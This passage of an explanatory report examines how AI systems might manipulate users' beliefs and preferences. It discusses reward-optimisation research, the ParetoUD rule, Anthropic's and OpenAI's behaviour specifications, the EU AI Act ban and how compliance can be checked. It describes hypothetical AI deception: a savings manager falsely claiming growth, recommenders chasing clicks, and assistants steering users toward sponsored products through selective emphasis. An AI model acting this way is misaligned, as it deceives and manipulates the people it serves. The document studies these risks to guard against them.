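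Lang and colleagues study systems trained to the optimum on such ratings, where what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. They prove that any such system that falls short of the truly best behaviour will show at least one of these failures. Their remedy is to model what the rater believed and use that to interpret the rating. In some settings this recovers the rater's values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which choice is best. In others, several sets of values fit the ratings equally well, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't show which set is right.

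The analysis leaves out the case that matters most for a chatbot, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the system does. Lang and colleagues mention, but set aside, an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. A conversational assistant also supplies much of its users' evidence by telling them things directly. The analysis also keeps the rater's values fixed, so it offers no protection against the pictures.

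### Planning less far ahead

A cruder remedy is to train a system only on what happens in the next step or two, so that it can't be rewarded for slowly changing someone. Over three steps, the system gets more reward for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist than for doing nothing, but over two steps it gets 0 for turning him and 20 for doing nothing.

Giving a system a short planning horizon rules out patient teaching along with patient manipulation, because explaining a difficult idea can also take many steps. It doesn't rule out quick tricks. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, because the trust it loses later doesn't count against it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

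### Acting only when every self agrees

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' name for the rule that gave every version of Alice a veto. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) It allows a policy $\pi$ if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, $\theta$ is any cognitive state the system could bring about, and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total as judged by someone in that state. The system picks an allowed policy that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another.

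For Bob, the rule works well. By his original standards, showing him any conspiracy theory yields 110 less reward than doing nothing, so his original self vetoes any policy that shows him one. But Diana's rewards are identical, so her tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise. In both cases, the rule allows only the policy of doing nothing.

The shopper's case is more encouraging, at least at first. There are two selves to consider, one who values a lasting B at 10 and one who values it at 20 after seeing the pictures. If the assistant does nothing, both get A, which they value at 6. If it shows good test results and sells B, they get 8 and 16, so both agree and the rule allows it. If it uses the pictures instead, they get 4 and 8, so the first self objects and the rule blocks it.

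This depends on judging the sale by what the tests showed. In Carroll and colleagues' account, cognitive states can include beliefs. If they do here, another self hasn't seen the tests, thinks B has a 0.4 chance of lasting, and values B at 4. That self vetoes the sale, so the rule also blocks persuasion by evidence.

The vetoes also come from selves who never exist. Suppose the assistant could use pictures of dirty machines to put the shopper off B until a B that lasts was worth only 5 to them. Even with good tests, that self would value B at 0.8 × 5 = 4 and object to the sale, even though the assistant doesn't plan to create that self. A more persuasive system can bring about more selves, so the rule tends to allow it to do less. This limit is arguably a reasonable precaution, but it makes the rule useless for the systems people would most like to learn from.

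"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a search page, because it has to put some product first. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if it permits nothing, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. They compared eight such objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### What developers tell their models

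AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It allows Claude to influence people with evidence and sound argument. Claude may also appeal to their emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. Under the document's rough test, influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is probably manipulative.

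This is close to the idea that emotions inform a choice when they fit the facts. It would allow the health assistant's warning about bowel cancer and rule out an AI companion's false claim to be lonely. The disclosure test would miss emotional blackmail that is done openly.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on how people use the models. In it, OpenAI commits to not allowing their use for "manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", among other things. An earlier version also barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting important viewpoints, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. That rule is valuable because it would cover the assistants that promoted sponsored books.

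OpenAI also tries to limit the model's own aims. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This should give a model less reason to manipulate people for their own good, but it doesn't help if a developer tells the model to manipulate them, so the specific prohibitions are needed for that case.

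Both companies' rules on influence are mainly about the means used, and they treat a new belief and a new fundamental preference alike. This is sensible for rules that a model has to apply mid-conversation, when it can't run an experiment on the user. The drawback is that a system could follow them in every reply and still change someone's tastes through months of familiarity.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

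In the European Union, some AI manipulation is illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
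- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. It can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". Under the guidelines, it also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from examples in its training data.

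#### Where persuasion stops being lawful

The European Commission's guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent, respects people's free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the EU AI Act's ban covers a distortion of behaviour only if it goes beyond lawful persuasion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system that appeals to emotion stays outside the ban if it is transparent and gives accurate information.

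The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the ban doesn't cover a system whose hallucinations mislead people, provided its maker has warned users that this can happen. Some of the false claims that persuasive models make might be exempt for this reason.

The weeks of pictures would almost certainly be legal. A disappointing coffee maker is not a significant harm, and the shopper knew the odds that B would last, so their ability to make an informed decision looks intact. The informed-decision condition fits influence on beliefs better than influence on fundamental preferences. The guidelines go further for subliminal techniques and mention effects on how people form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers that criterion highly subjective and possibly hard to apply.

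The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest penalties. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The firm adds that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, though courts will probably find them persuasive.

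The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. One change, described in Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, gave makers until 2 December 2026 to add a machine-readable mark to the output of generative AI systems that were already on the market. The mark identifies a message as AI-generated but doesn't show what information the message leaves out.

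### Can anyone check compliance?

How easy a rule is to check depends largely on what it judges.

| Rule | What it judges | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Intention, in the sense of what the system gains by changing | The training score and a correct causal diagram |
| Correct beliefs | Outcome | Agreed facts, and people's utilities |
| ParetoUD | Outcome, by every possible self's standards | A list of those selves and what each would want |
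| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on influence | Mainly means | Conversations, and comparisons between them |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Means, effect on the decision, and harm | A comparison group, and evidence of impaired judgement and harm |

Rules about means are the easiest to check, because a developer can read what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports early results on how well its models follow the Spec across many scenarios. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and Anthropic promises to report the gaps in documents such as the system cards it publishes with its models.

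Selective emphasis is harder to find. A single description of a sponsored book may look fair, so a tester would have to compare it with the assistant's descriptions of similar unsponsored books. Finding no manipulative methods isn't evidence that people's preferences stayed the same, since automated manipulation scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

To apply the two outcome rules, researchers would have to measure users' beliefs and utilities separately. They could use bets and questions about hypothetical odds to measure these in a sample of users, then test a new version of an assistant on that sample before releasing it. This seems feasible for preferences about coffee makers. ParetoUD would be much harder to apply, because most of the selves whose views it requires have never existed and can't answer questions.

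An authority enforcing Article 5(1)(a) could use a comparison group to show that people decided differently because of an AI system. But good information changes decisions too, so the authority would also need to find out what people understood when they decided. A company's records of clicks and sales won't contain that.
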